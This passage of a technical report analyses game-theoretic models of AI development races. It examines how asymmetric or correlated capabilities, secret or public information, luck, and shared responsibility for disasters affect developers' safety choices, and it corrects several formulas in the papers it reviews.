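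Emery-Xu and colleagues assume an even spread "for simplicity and without much loss of generality", and write that highly capable states always choose higher safety levels when information is private. But the even spread affects which developer is more careful. The luck in their model would weaken the reversal, though, because a small increase in performance no longer guarantees that a developer overtakes the rivals just ahead.

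### A known favourite

In the races so far, every developer draws its capability from the same distribution. But developers often know in advance that one of them is probably stronger, for instance because it has more money or chips, even if they do not know by how much.

*Asymmetric Auctions* (Maskin and Riley, 2000) studies the equivalent auction, in which a "strong" bidder and a "weak" bidder draw their values from different distributions. Its results apply to the race when there are two developers and the enmity is 1. They rely on a strict assumption about the favourite's advantage. Given that both capabilities are below any given level, the favourite's must be at least as likely as the underdog's to be near that level.

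Under this condition, a favourite chooses more safety than an underdog with the same capability. A favourite also chooses more safety against an underdog than against another favourite, and an underdog chooses less safety against a favourite than against another underdog. Being known as strong therefore leads a developer to choose more safety, apart from the effect of actually being strong.

One of Maskin and Riley's examples has an exact solution. In the version below, the favourite's capability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.5 and the underdog's from 0 to 0.75. The last column shows the safety level in a race between equals, whose capabilities are drawn from the same uniform distribution (calculated here from Maskin and Riley's formulas).

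| Capability | Favourite | Underdog | Race between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | – | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 1.00 | – | 0.75 |

If both developers kept to the basic rule and gave up half their capability, the strongest possible favourite would have a performance of 0.75 and the strongest underdog 0.375. That favourite could give up half of its performance and still be sure of winning. Favourites therefore shift towards safety, which brings their performance closer to the underdog's. Each small cut in safety then lets the underdog overtake more of them, so it cuts further. The underdog's safety level peaks at 0.26, when its capability is 0.68, and falls slightly at higher capabilities, even though each developer's capability is evenly spread.

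The more capable developer also no longer always wins. For example, an underdog with capability 0.5 narrowly beats a favourite with capability 0.6. The underdog would win a quarter of races if both took full precautions, but in equilibrium it wins a third. A disaster follows 78 percent of the underdog's wins, compared with 43 percent of the favourite's, so the underdog causes almost half of all disasters (the text's own calculation).

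If the favourite is far enough ahead, it performs just well enough to be sure of winning and puts the rest of its capability into safety. Maskin and Riley consider a weak bidder with a value between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder with a value between 2 and 3. The strong bidder always bids 1, the lowest bid that is sure to win. Halving these numbers gives a race in which the underdog's capability is at most 0.5 and the favourite's is between 1 and 1.5. The favourite always chooses a performance of 0.5, so its safety level rises from 0.5 to 1 as its capability rises from 1 to 1.5. The underdog takes no precautions, which does no harm in this race because it never wins.

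### Capabilities that rise together

The basic model also treats developers' capabilities as independent of each other. This is doubtful for AI, because developers read the same research and buy similar chips, so their capabilities may well rise together.

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, study bidders whose values are linked in this way. They call values "affiliated" if a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. For two developers with a joint density f, this means that

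f(x′, y′) × f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y) × f(x, y′)

whenever x′ is above x and y′ is above y. In other words, the developers are more likely to be strong together or weak together than to be strong and weak separately. Independent capabilities are the borderline case, where the two sides are equal.

In Milgrom and Weber's equilibrium, a bidder with a higher value bids more, so in a race with an enmity of 1, performance still rises with capability. The equation for safety also keeps its form:

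s′(x) = 1 − s(x) × f(x | x)/F(x | x).

Here F(· | x) is the distribution of the strongest rival's capability, given that the developer's own capability is x. Milgrom and Weber prove that affiliation makes f/F at any point larger for a developer with a higher capability. A strong developer has reason to think its rivals are strong too, so it expects more of them to be close to its own level. This pushes its safety level down and works against the usual advantage of being strong.

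A two-developer example in one of their footnotes shows how large the effect can be. With probability 1/2, both developers' capabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Otherwise, both are evenly spread between 1 and 2, perhaps because a breakthrough reached everyone. Each developer's capability, taken alone, is evenly spread between 0 and 2, just as in a race with independent capabilities and a maximum of 2. But in the text's own translation of the auction, with an enmity of 1, the developers' safety levels are very different from those in the independent race.

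| Capability | Safety level if capabilities are independent | Safety level if capabilities rise together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A developer with a capability of 0.9 knows that the breakthrough has not happened and that its capability is near the top of the range. A developer with a capability of 1.1 knows that the breakthrough has happened and that its rival is probably ahead, so it abandons almost all its precautions, even though it is more capable than the first developer and has more than twice the performance. The disaster risk for the whole race is 67 percent, compared with 33 percent when capabilities are independent.

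Real links between developers are probably looser than this, and a looser link would lower safety less abruptly. But the example separates being capable from being ahead, which the basic model combines. If a breakthrough adds the same amount to everyone's capability and they all know it, nobody's expected lead changes. With an enmity of 1, each developer then keeps the same safety level and puts the entire gain into performance.

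## Is the race safer when capabilities are secret or known?

The race is safest when developers know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether secrecy or openness is the next safest depends mainly on the enmity between developers and on the maximum capability. When every capability is public, a developer's safety level depends only on how far ahead it is.

### When nobody knows any capability

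A developer that doesn't know its own capability cannot base its safety level on it, so in a symmetric equilibrium every developer chooses the same safety level, s. The winner then depends on capability, and each of the n developers wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose that one developer cuts its safety by a small amount ε. It overtakes any rival that was ahead by less than ε, and the chance that the strongest rival is in that position is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. As in the private case, overtaking is worth e × s. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of races that the developer would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues set the gain equal to the cost:

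e × s × ε/μ = ε/n,

so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

In this model, learning its own capability never makes a developer more careful. With two developers and e = μ = 1, developers who don't know their own capability all choose a safety level of 0.5. If each developer knew its own capability, its safety level would be half of that capability, so even the strongest possible developer would only reach 0.5. In general, the private rule gives the strongest possible developer a safety level of μ/(e(n − 1) + 1), which is never more than the μ/(en) given by the no-information rule, because e is at most 1.

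This happens because strong developers with private knowledge use part of their advantage for safety, which brings their performance closer to that of weak developers. A small cut in safety then lets a developer overtake more rivals. In the example, a developer that cuts safety by 0.01 overtakes rivals with up to 0.02 more capability in the private case, but only up to 0.01 more when no developer knows any capability, even its own.

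Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the no-information case as a lower limit on what real competitors know, since a state usually has some idea of how to build the technology.

### When everyone knows every capability

Suppose A has capability 2, B has capability 1.8, and enmity is 0.4. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its performance is 1.5. To match that, B would have to lower its safety level to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3 to B. Losing is worth the same, because B gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 when A wins, so B has no reason to overtake.

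If A chose a higher safety level, B could overtake it more cheaply and would want to. If A chose a lower one, it would be giving up safety for nothing. A's safety level is therefore the highest one at which B is still willing to lose. For a lead of Δ (delta), B would need a safety level of s − Δ to catch up, and it gets (1 − e)s if it lets A win. Setting these equal gives

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

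With more than two developers, Δ is the gap between the top two. The runner-up sets its safety level just low enough to stop the leader from raising its own. In a two-developer race where the lead is less than e, that level is (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.3 in the example. The runner-up's low safety does no harm at this stage, because the runner-up never wins.

The leader is at least as careful as its rival, but its safety level depends on the size of its lead, not on its own capability. If enmity is 1, a developer with capability 5 chooses a safety level of 0.1 against a rival with capability 4.9, while a developer with capability 0.6 chooses 0.6 against a rival with capability 0. If the two developers are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

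### Comparing the three cases

The table gives the disaster risk for two developers, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 9 | 0% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In the first row, private and public information are equally dangerous. When enmity is 1, a developer chooses a safety level equal to its actual lead if information is public, or to the lead it expects to have if it wins if information is private. The expected lead is the average of the actual leads, so the winner is equally careful on average in both cases. Auction theorists call this revenue equivalence. Under standard conditions, a first-price auction raises as much on average as one where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

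At an enmity of 1, public and private information are equally safe unless μ is above 1. Public information is then more dangerous, because a safety level cannot exceed 1. Suppose that a developer with capability 2 is equally likely to be ahead by any amount between 0 and 2. With private information, it takes every precaution because its expected lead is 1. With public information, it takes every precaution when its lead is above 1 and cuts precautions when its lead is below 1. Larger leads cannot make up for these cuts, because safety is already at its maximum, so the average safety level is only 0.75 (the text's own calculation).

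Lower enmity, by contrast, favors public capabilities. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level in the public case, if that level is below the maximum, but raises a developer's safety level by only a third in the private case. A runner-up that knows the gap can see how much safety it would have to give up to overtake, and with low enmity this is not worth it. A developer that does not know its rivals' capabilities must always consider that one of them may be only just ahead, so that a tiny cut in safety would be enough to overtake it. As enmity approaches 0, the disaster risk at μ = 1 approaches 0 in the public case but stays at 1/3 in the private case.

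At high values of μ, private information is much safer because a disaster happens only if all n developers are weak. With public information, Armstrong and colleagues point out, a disaster can happen whenever the top two developers are close in capability, and the probability of this falls in proportion to 1/μ instead of 1/μ^n. More developers make a close race more likely. At e = 1 and μ = 9, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 1.6 to 0.9 percent with private information but raises it from 11 to 24 percent with public information (this report's own calculation).

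Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. They suggest encouraging developers to share what they know when enmity and maximum capability are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher.

#### Where public information becomes more dangerous

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition for the public case to be the riskier one when luck plays no part:

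μ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e).

The published article and both earlier versions print a cube, but it should be a square. If μ is at least e + 1, the formulas for two developers simplify to

private risk = (e + 1)²/(3μ²)

public risk = e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

The public risk is therefore higher when

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

At e = 0.5, private information is safer above μ = 2.42 according to the printed condition and above μ = 1.67 according to the corrected one. At μ = 2, the risk is 19 percent with private information and 23 percent with public information, which agrees with the corrected condition but not the printed one. The error makes public information look safer over a wider range of μ than it is.

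Even the corrected condition applies only if μ is at least e + 1. When enmity (e) is above about 0.62, the change happens at a μ below that, where the private-information formula is different. At an enmity of 0.9, for example, it happens at μ ≈ 1.44 (the text's own calculation).

### Adding luck

All of these results assume that the developer with the higher performance is certain to win, so a tiny cut in safety can turn a sure loss into a sure win. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the 2023 article, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object that the danger of public information depends on this assumption, because developers know about even a minute advantage and can count on it to decide the race.

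In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example of luck from the race for the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor. Soviet scientists, who were behind overall, had already discovered that graphite would work but had failed to apply it.

The 2023 model therefore makes winning a matter of probability. It uses a logistic contest function, in which A's chance of beating B is

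P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B))).

Here m is decisiveness. If m is 0, each developer wins half the time, whatever it does. If A's performance is 0.2 higher than B's, A wins 69 percent of races when m is 4, 88 percent when m is 10 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the technology improves on an existing one. The 2022 draft applies this to AI. If developers can reach very powerful AI by applying known methods with more computing power, a lead in computing power may decide the race. If they first need to find a new algorithm, a developer that is behind could find it first.

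#### Two developers that know their capabilities

Luck matters most to developers that know they are equally capable. Each wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by only mε/4, and each extra win is worth e × s. The cost is ε/2. Setting the two equal gives

s = 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1.

When enmity is 1, the safety level is 0.2 if m is 10 and 0.5 if m is 4, and both developers take every precaution if m is 2. If luck played no part, they would take no precautions. The race to the bottom between equally capable developers therefore depends on the assumption that the better performer always wins.

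The next table extends this to developers with a known capability gap, again at an enmity of 1 (the text's own calculation). Each cell gives the leader's safety level, the runner-up's safety level and the disaster risk.

| Lead | m = 4 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 50% | 0.20, 0.20, 80% | 0, 0, 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.58, 0.44, 48% | 0.29, 0.15, 76% | 0.20, 0, 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.72, 0.38, 39% | 0.49, 0.13, 58% | 0.50, 0, 50% |

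The leader's safety level still rises with its lead, but a little luck can make the race more dangerous when the lead is large. With a lead of 0.5 and no luck, the reckless runner-up never wins. With a little luck (m = 10), the runner-up wins about a fifth of the time with a safety level of only 0.13, and the leader is hardly more careful than it is without luck.

#### The results for all three cases

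Emery-Xu and colleagues' first three propositions give the equilibrium for each information case. When nobody knows any capability, both developers choose

s = μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), up to a maximum of 1,

where F is the distribution of capability after adding luck. More luck makes F(μ) − F(0) smaller and so makes both developers more careful. The private formula is the one for a general distribution, with this F. The public case has exactly one equilibrium, but no simple formula for it.

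The fourth proposition is that the disaster risk rises with decisiveness in the first two cases, unless that risk is 0. For the public case, they prove only that the risk is higher without luck than when luck decides everything. In their simulations, the public risk rises sharply with m at first, then falls slightly once m passes 20, which fits the table above.

The fifth proposition states that the race is at least as safe when nobody knows any capability as it is with private information, but that whether private or public information is safer depends on m. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is riskier than public information when m is below about 6 and safer when m is above that.

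To explain the change, Emery-Xu and colleagues start with a race without luck, then add some. With public information, the two developers have almost the same performance, so a little luck greatly reduces the leader's chance of winning and the reward for cutting safety, and both become much more careful. With private information, the winner is usually further ahead, so the same amount of luck has less effect. They conclude that openness is safer early on, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy is safer near the end.

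### Does luck really make openness safer?

This conclusion depends on the formula for the private case, which appears to solve a different game from the one that the article describes.

The 2022 draft's proof of the formula adds each developer's luck to its capability, then has the rival choose its safety level based on the total. The rival therefore chooses as if it already knew how lucky it would be, but in the game the article describes, luck comes after both developers have chosen. The published article gives the same formula.

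If μ is almost 0, all developers have almost the same capability and there is nothing to keep secret, so the three information cases should give the same safety level. At an enmity of 1, the no-information formula and the public equilibrium both give 2/m, but the private formula gives only 1.39/m (the text's own calculation).

The table compares the disaster risks at μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. The public risks and the first set of private risks for m = 4 and m = 7 come from the 2022 draft. The draft gives an enmity of 0.2 beside these numbers, but they match 0.9, the value in its chart. The no-information column, the last private column and the last row were calculated for this report. The last private column is approximate and comes from solving the game numerically with luck arriving after the choice. The last row uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

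| Decisiveness | Nobody knows | Private, with the paper's formula | Public | Private, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% | 23% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% | 37% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the paper's formula, private information is riskier than public information at m = 4 and safer at m = 7. In the recalculation, it is safer at both, so the ranking no longer changes at m = 6. Without luck, the risks under private and public information are almost exactly equal, because μ = 1.44 is the value at which the ranking changes when enmity is 0.9.

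This removes the main support for the claim that luck makes openness safer, at least at these values. The recalculation covers only one combination of enmity and maximum capability, so it does not show that secrecy is always safer when luck matters. The clearest argument for openness still comes from the race without luck, where openness is safer if both enmity and maximum capability are low.

The other main results are unaffected. Luck makes the race safer overall in both private columns, and having no information is the safest case. A more capable developer chooses more safety in the private case. When m is 4, the recalculated safety level is 0.44 at a capability of 0.12, 0.63 at 0.60 and 0.89 at 1.08. Performance also rises with capability.

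### The missile gap, Sputnik and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, which differ in whether capabilities were known and how far rivals trailed a capable leader.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

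In the missile case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind, so it built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40.

This fits the idea that a competitor takes more risks when it thinks it is weak. But by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered its mistake. The model is also about how much care a competitor takes, which the number of missiles doesn't measure, because a country can build many missiles carefully or a few carelessly.

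The explanation of Soviet behaviour also changed between versions. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' working paper of August 2023, Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so could develop their missiles more slowly. According to the published article, Soviet leaders were exaggerating their strength to persuade the United States to give up. The model is consistent with both explanations, so the case is weak evidence for the model.

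The space race is meant to show what happens when competitors learn that they are close. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he gave the delayed American satellite project priority again. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. However, Sputnik not only revealed a Soviet capability but also embarrassed the United States and raised the value of catching up, which in the model would be a change in enmity. The case therefore cannot show how much each effect contributed to the American response.

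South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, all in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy avoided a race because rivals did not know how far behind they were. But in the private-information model, every developer knows it is in a race and is unsure only about the others' capabilities. Hiding a programme can prevent a race from starting, which is a different benefit of secrecy.

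On the treaty, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that countries such as Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but choose not to race, since everyone knows how far behind they would be. But the treaty also offers its members peaceful nuclear technology, and a country that tried to build a bomb would risk retaliation. Either incentive could explain their restraint without the model.

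A fifth example concerns decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent heavily on it and went ahead with the first test despite Teller's fears. The model predicts this order of events, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, and greater enmity would have had the same effect as greater decisiveness.

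The cases make the model easier to understand, but they do not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination, already knowing how each had turned out. A test would need a measure of precautions and a way to select races without regard to their outcomes.

### Would a developer reveal its capability?

The models fix what each developer knows about capabilities, but a real developer can publish its results or hide them. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this choice to future work. They cite Meirowitz and Sartori, who argue that states prefer to keep their military capabilities secret to get a better bargain, even when this makes war more likely.

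The basic model gives a similar answer for two developers with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1 (the text's own calculation). Suppose one developer, A, has a capability of 0.8. If both developers keep their capabilities private, A wins 80 percent of the time with a safety level of 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.32. If both reveal their capabilities, A's safety level equals its lead over the other developer, and its expected payoff is again 0.32.

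If only A reveals its capability, its payoff falls to 0.16. B now knows A's capability and could narrowly beat any performance it can predict, so A has to vary its safety level at random. On average, A does no better than if it chose a performance of 0.4 and B took no precautions. In that case, A would have a safety level of 0.4 and beat every rival with a capability below 0.4.

A also does better by staying silent if B reveals its capability. Suppose B's capability is known to be 0.6. If A reveals its capability too, its payoff is its lead of 0.2. If A stays silent, B never chooses a performance above 0.51, because it could get a higher payoff by being more careful and accepting a lower chance of winning. A can then be sure of winning with a safety level of about 0.29.

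Staying silent is therefore better for A, whatever its capability and whatever the rival does. Weak and strong developers both prefer silence, so the rival can't infer A's capability from it.

A binding agreement to share information could still benefit both developers if enmity (e) is lower. A developer's average payoff in a two-developer race is (1 − disaster risk) × (1 − e/2), so before they learn their capabilities, both prefer secrecy or openness, whichever is safer. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, their average payoff is 0.33 if both keep their capabilities private and 0.44 if both reveal them.

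Such an agreement would need a way to check what developers reveal. The calculation assumes that they either tell the truth or stay silent, but they could also lie, as Khrushchev did in his boast. A weak developer would like its rival to believe that the race is already lost. A demonstration is harder to fake than a claim. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states may want to show their strength to deter rivals, as with the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953.

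Companies also have reasons to reveal their capabilities that the model leaves out. According to the 2022 draft, research papers and demonstrations bring prestige and attention, which a company may need to raise money, but they also help its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. This could raise enmity or prevent an agreement that would make the race safer, even where secrecy itself reduces the risk.

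## What if a developer that loses can also cause the disaster?

If a losing developer can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous when enmity is high but can become much safer when it is lower. Weak developers also become more careful unless they get nothing from a rival's success, so the least careful developer may be a moderately capable one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues mention two ways a losing developer could do harm. It might run risky tests while still trying to win, or respond to the leader by using a less mature version of the technology.

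### Sharing responsibility for safety

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their two-developer race by making total safety a weighted average:

total safety = γ × winner's safety level + (1 − γ) × loser's safety level.

The winner's weight, γ (gamma), is between 0.5 and 1. Only the winner's precautions matter at γ = 1, as in the basic model, while both developers' precautions matter equally at γ = 0.5. If the winner's safety level is 0.9, the loser's is 0.4 and γ is 0.75, total safety is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775.

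This changes what a developer loses by cutting its own safety. If it wins, the cut now reduces total safety by only γ times its size. If it loses, the cut still reduces total safety, by 1 − γ times its size, and the developer cares about this as long as enmity is below 1. The expected cost of a cut of size ε is therefore ε × V(x), where

V(x) = γF(x) + (1 − e)(1 − γ)(1 − F(x)).

Here F(x) is the developer's chance of winning. The gain from a cut is the same as before, because a rival just ahead has almost the same safety level, so total safety hardly depends on which of them wins.

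At an enmity of 1, the second part of V disappears and only the weaker incentive remains. With capability spread evenly and no luck, the rule becomes

s(x) = γx/(1 + γ).

A developer with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45 when γ is 1 and 0.30 when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0.5, cutting safety by 0.01 takes the developer past rivals up to 0.015 ahead. It gains 0.015 × 0.30 = 0.0045 from passing them and loses the same amount, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0045, from the cut (the text's own calculation).

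Emery-Xu and colleagues call this the public-good effect. Each developer bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions, but part of the benefit goes to its rival. The researchers compare this to air pollution, where states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. They attribute the difference to each state keeping more of the benefit from its own sulphur cuts.

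With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, the disaster risk rises from 67 percent at γ = 1 to 83 percent at γ = 0.5. Half of this increase would happen even if neither developer changed its behavior, because the loser is the less careful of the two and its safety level now affects the risk. The other half comes from the weaker incentive (the text's own calculation).

### The general formulas

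Emery-Xu and colleagues' sixth proposition covers the no-information case, where both developers choose

s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), up to a maximum of 1.

This is the earlier no-information formula multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ), so a lower γ reduces safety unless both developers are already at the maximum.

The seventh proposition covers private information:

s(x) = (the integral of V(t)^p from t = x₀ to x)/V(x)^p, up to a maximum of 1,

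where p = e/(γ − (1 − e)(1 − γ)). Performance still rises with capability. The lower limit, x₀, depends on the other parameters, and in a race without luck it is −1 if both γ and e are below 1 (the text's own calculation). With luck, the proposition uses the same adjusted F as the earlier private-information formula, so it has the same problem with the timing of luck. The results below for private information leave luck out.

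The limit of −1 comes from the weakest possible developer. It is certain to lose, so it gains nothing by cutting its precautions. But because a losing developer can now cause a disaster, its precautions reduce that risk. It prefers a rival's safe win to a disaster, so it takes every precaution.

The next table compares safety levels at γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, with a maximum capability of 1 (the text's own calculation).

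| Capability | e = 0.9, γ = 1 | e = 0.9, γ = 0.5 | e = 0.5, γ = 1 | e = 0.5, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

When γ is 0.5, safety first falls with capability and then rises. Weak developers are careful because they expect to lose, and strong ones can take some care because they are ahead. At an enmity of 0.9, the least careful developer has a capability of about 0.3. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which developers of moderately high capability become the riskiest. They call it a selection effect because these developers are also more likely to win than the weak ones.

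### Does sharing make the race more dangerous?

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the risk of disaster is higher when a developer that loses can also cause it. They simulated races with an enmity of 0.9, a maximum capability of 1.44 and a decisiveness (m) of 5 or 10. In all three information cases, the risk rose as γ fell from 1 to 0.5. When nobody knows any capability, their formula gives an increase from 1 to 46 percent at m = 5 and from 11 to 51 percent at m = 10 (calculated here from the sixth proposition).

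But an enmity of 0.9 is close to the maximum. The table below gives the disaster risk at other levels of enmity when capabilities are private, luck plays no part and the maximum capability is 1 (the text's own calculation).

| Enmity | γ = 1 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 62% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 23% | 17% |

Sharing responsibility equally makes this race more dangerous only if enmity is above about 0.86. At an enmity of 0.5, it cuts the risk by more than two thirds. When enmity is below 1/3, every developer takes every precaution.

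The improvement is so large because when weak developers take more precautions, stronger ones can too. In the basic model, the weakest developer has no capability and takes no precautions, so its performance is 0. When its precautions matter even if it loses, it takes all of them, and its performance falls to −1. A slightly stronger developer can then beat it while being almost as careful, and the next one can beat that developer in the same way, so even the strongest developers face less pressure from weaker rivals. This also removes an odd feature of the basic model, where developers with almost no enmity still run a one-in-three risk of disaster.

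Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in their summary that weak developers become more careful, but they say that shirking outweighs this. According to the calculation above, whether it does depends on enmity. It also depends on what developers know. If no developer knows any capability, including its own, then none knows that it is weak, and sharing responsibility equally at an enmity of 0.5 raises the risk from 0 to 25 percent. Having no information is then more dangerous than having private information, the reverse of the order in the basic model. In simulations with public capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that sharing responsibility can make the race very dangerous even when enmity is low.

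A note in the published article gives a condition for weak developers to take every precaution. It says that every developer with at most average capability does so if

γ < (1 − 2e)/(2 − e).

The working paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives the same condition. Its right-hand side is below 0.5 for any positive enmity, but γ is never below 0.5 in this model, so the condition can never hold and the printed threshold must be wrong. The idea behind the note is still sound, because weak developers do become more careful. Without luck, every developer takes full precautions when (1 − e)(1 − γ) ≥ e/μ (the text's own calculation).

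Emery-Xu and colleagues write that if losers can cause a disaster, policymakers should pay less attention to weak developers and more to strong ones, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. But in the model, this possibility shifts disasters toward weaker developers. When γ = μ = e = 1, a developer with capability 0.9 causes a disaster in about 50 percent of races and one with capability 0.3 in about 26 percent. When γ is 0.5, the figures are 35 and 45 percent, because the weaker developer can now do as much damage as the stronger one (this report's own calculation). Helping the leader may still be worthwhile if the leader is easier to influence, but in the model a regulator has more reason to watch the other developers when losers can cause a disaster.

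### When the least careful developer sets the risk

A weighted average lets one developer's care make up for another's recklessness. If the winner takes every precaution and the loser takes none, total safety at γ = 0.5 is still 0.5. A weighted average therefore poorly describes a disaster that any single system could cause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone.

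*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this case. Each of n developers chooses r, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. A higher r makes the system more powerful and more dangerous. A catastrophe occurs if any developer's r exceeds a threshold that nobody knows, so the probability of a catastrophe, D, depends only on the highest r chosen.

If no catastrophe happens, a developer wins with a probability of

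r^α/(the sum of every developer's r^α).

The parameter α (alpha) works like decisiveness, in that a higher α makes the developer with the fewest restrictions more likely to win. Each developer's payoff is −1 from a catastrophe, 0 from losing safely, and v from winning, where v can differ between developers. At v = 1, a developer is indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe.

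In any equilibrium without randomization, all developers choose the same r. If one developer were more careful than the least careful one, it could loosen its restrictions to match. It would then win more often without making a catastrophe more likely, because the least careful developer already determines the risk. It would therefore gain by switching, so unequal choices can't be an equilibrium.

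Now suppose that all n developers choose r, and one considers a higher level, y, which would raise its chance of winning from 1/n to P. It has no reason to switch if

v × [(1 − D(y))P − (1 − D(r))/n] ≤ D(y) − D(r).

The right-hand side, the added risk of catastrophe, is the same for everyone. The left-hand side is the added chance of a safe victory times the value of winning, v, so the developer with the highest v is the most tempted to depart from r. If that developer is content with r, so are all the others. The common level r therefore depends only on the developer that values winning most, however cautious its rivals are.

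Many levels can satisfy this condition, and having no restrictions is always an equilibrium. Polborn argues that developers would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium, and that they would reach it if they moved in turn instead of simultaneously. If loosening restrictions also costs money, developers with a much lower v may loosen theirs less than the others do, but the most eager developer still determines the risk.

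### Why two competitors can be the worst number

A single developer has nobody to beat, so it has no reason to take any risk in this model. Adding a second developer creates the danger, but adding more can reduce it. If a developer loosens its restrictions by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by about α(n − 1)/n² percentage points, where n is the number of developers. When α is 30, that is 7.5 points with two developers but only 2.7 with ten, because a small loosening is less likely to decide a race against many rivals. The harm from a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of developers, since it is just as bad for each one however many others it affects.

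Polborn gives an example where the risk rises in proportion to r and winning is worth 0.1 to the most eager developer, a tenth of what a catastrophe costs. The formula for the safest equilibrium is

D = 1/(1 + n²(1 + v/n)/((n − 1)αv)).

This formula applies only to small steps. With ten developers and α = 30, loosening restrictions by a tenth would raise a developer's chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, so a step that large can be worthwhile even when a tiny one is not. The table therefore also gives the lowest risk at which no step of any size benefits the developer (this report's calculation).

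| Developers | α = 3, formula | α = 3, all steps | α = 30, formula | α = 30, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

Two developers are still the worst case, but adding more helps less than the formula suggests, especially when α is high. The 42 percent risk of disaster is striking because neither developer values winning very much. Each has an expected payoff of about −0.39, whereas the same chance of winning without the risk would give each 0.05.

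Polborn's result also requires v to be at most 1. If v is higher, three developers can be worse than two, because a developer with more rivals is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a catastrophe. In a later model by Polborn, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, more firms make the race riskier, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

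### What happens to the more capable developer?

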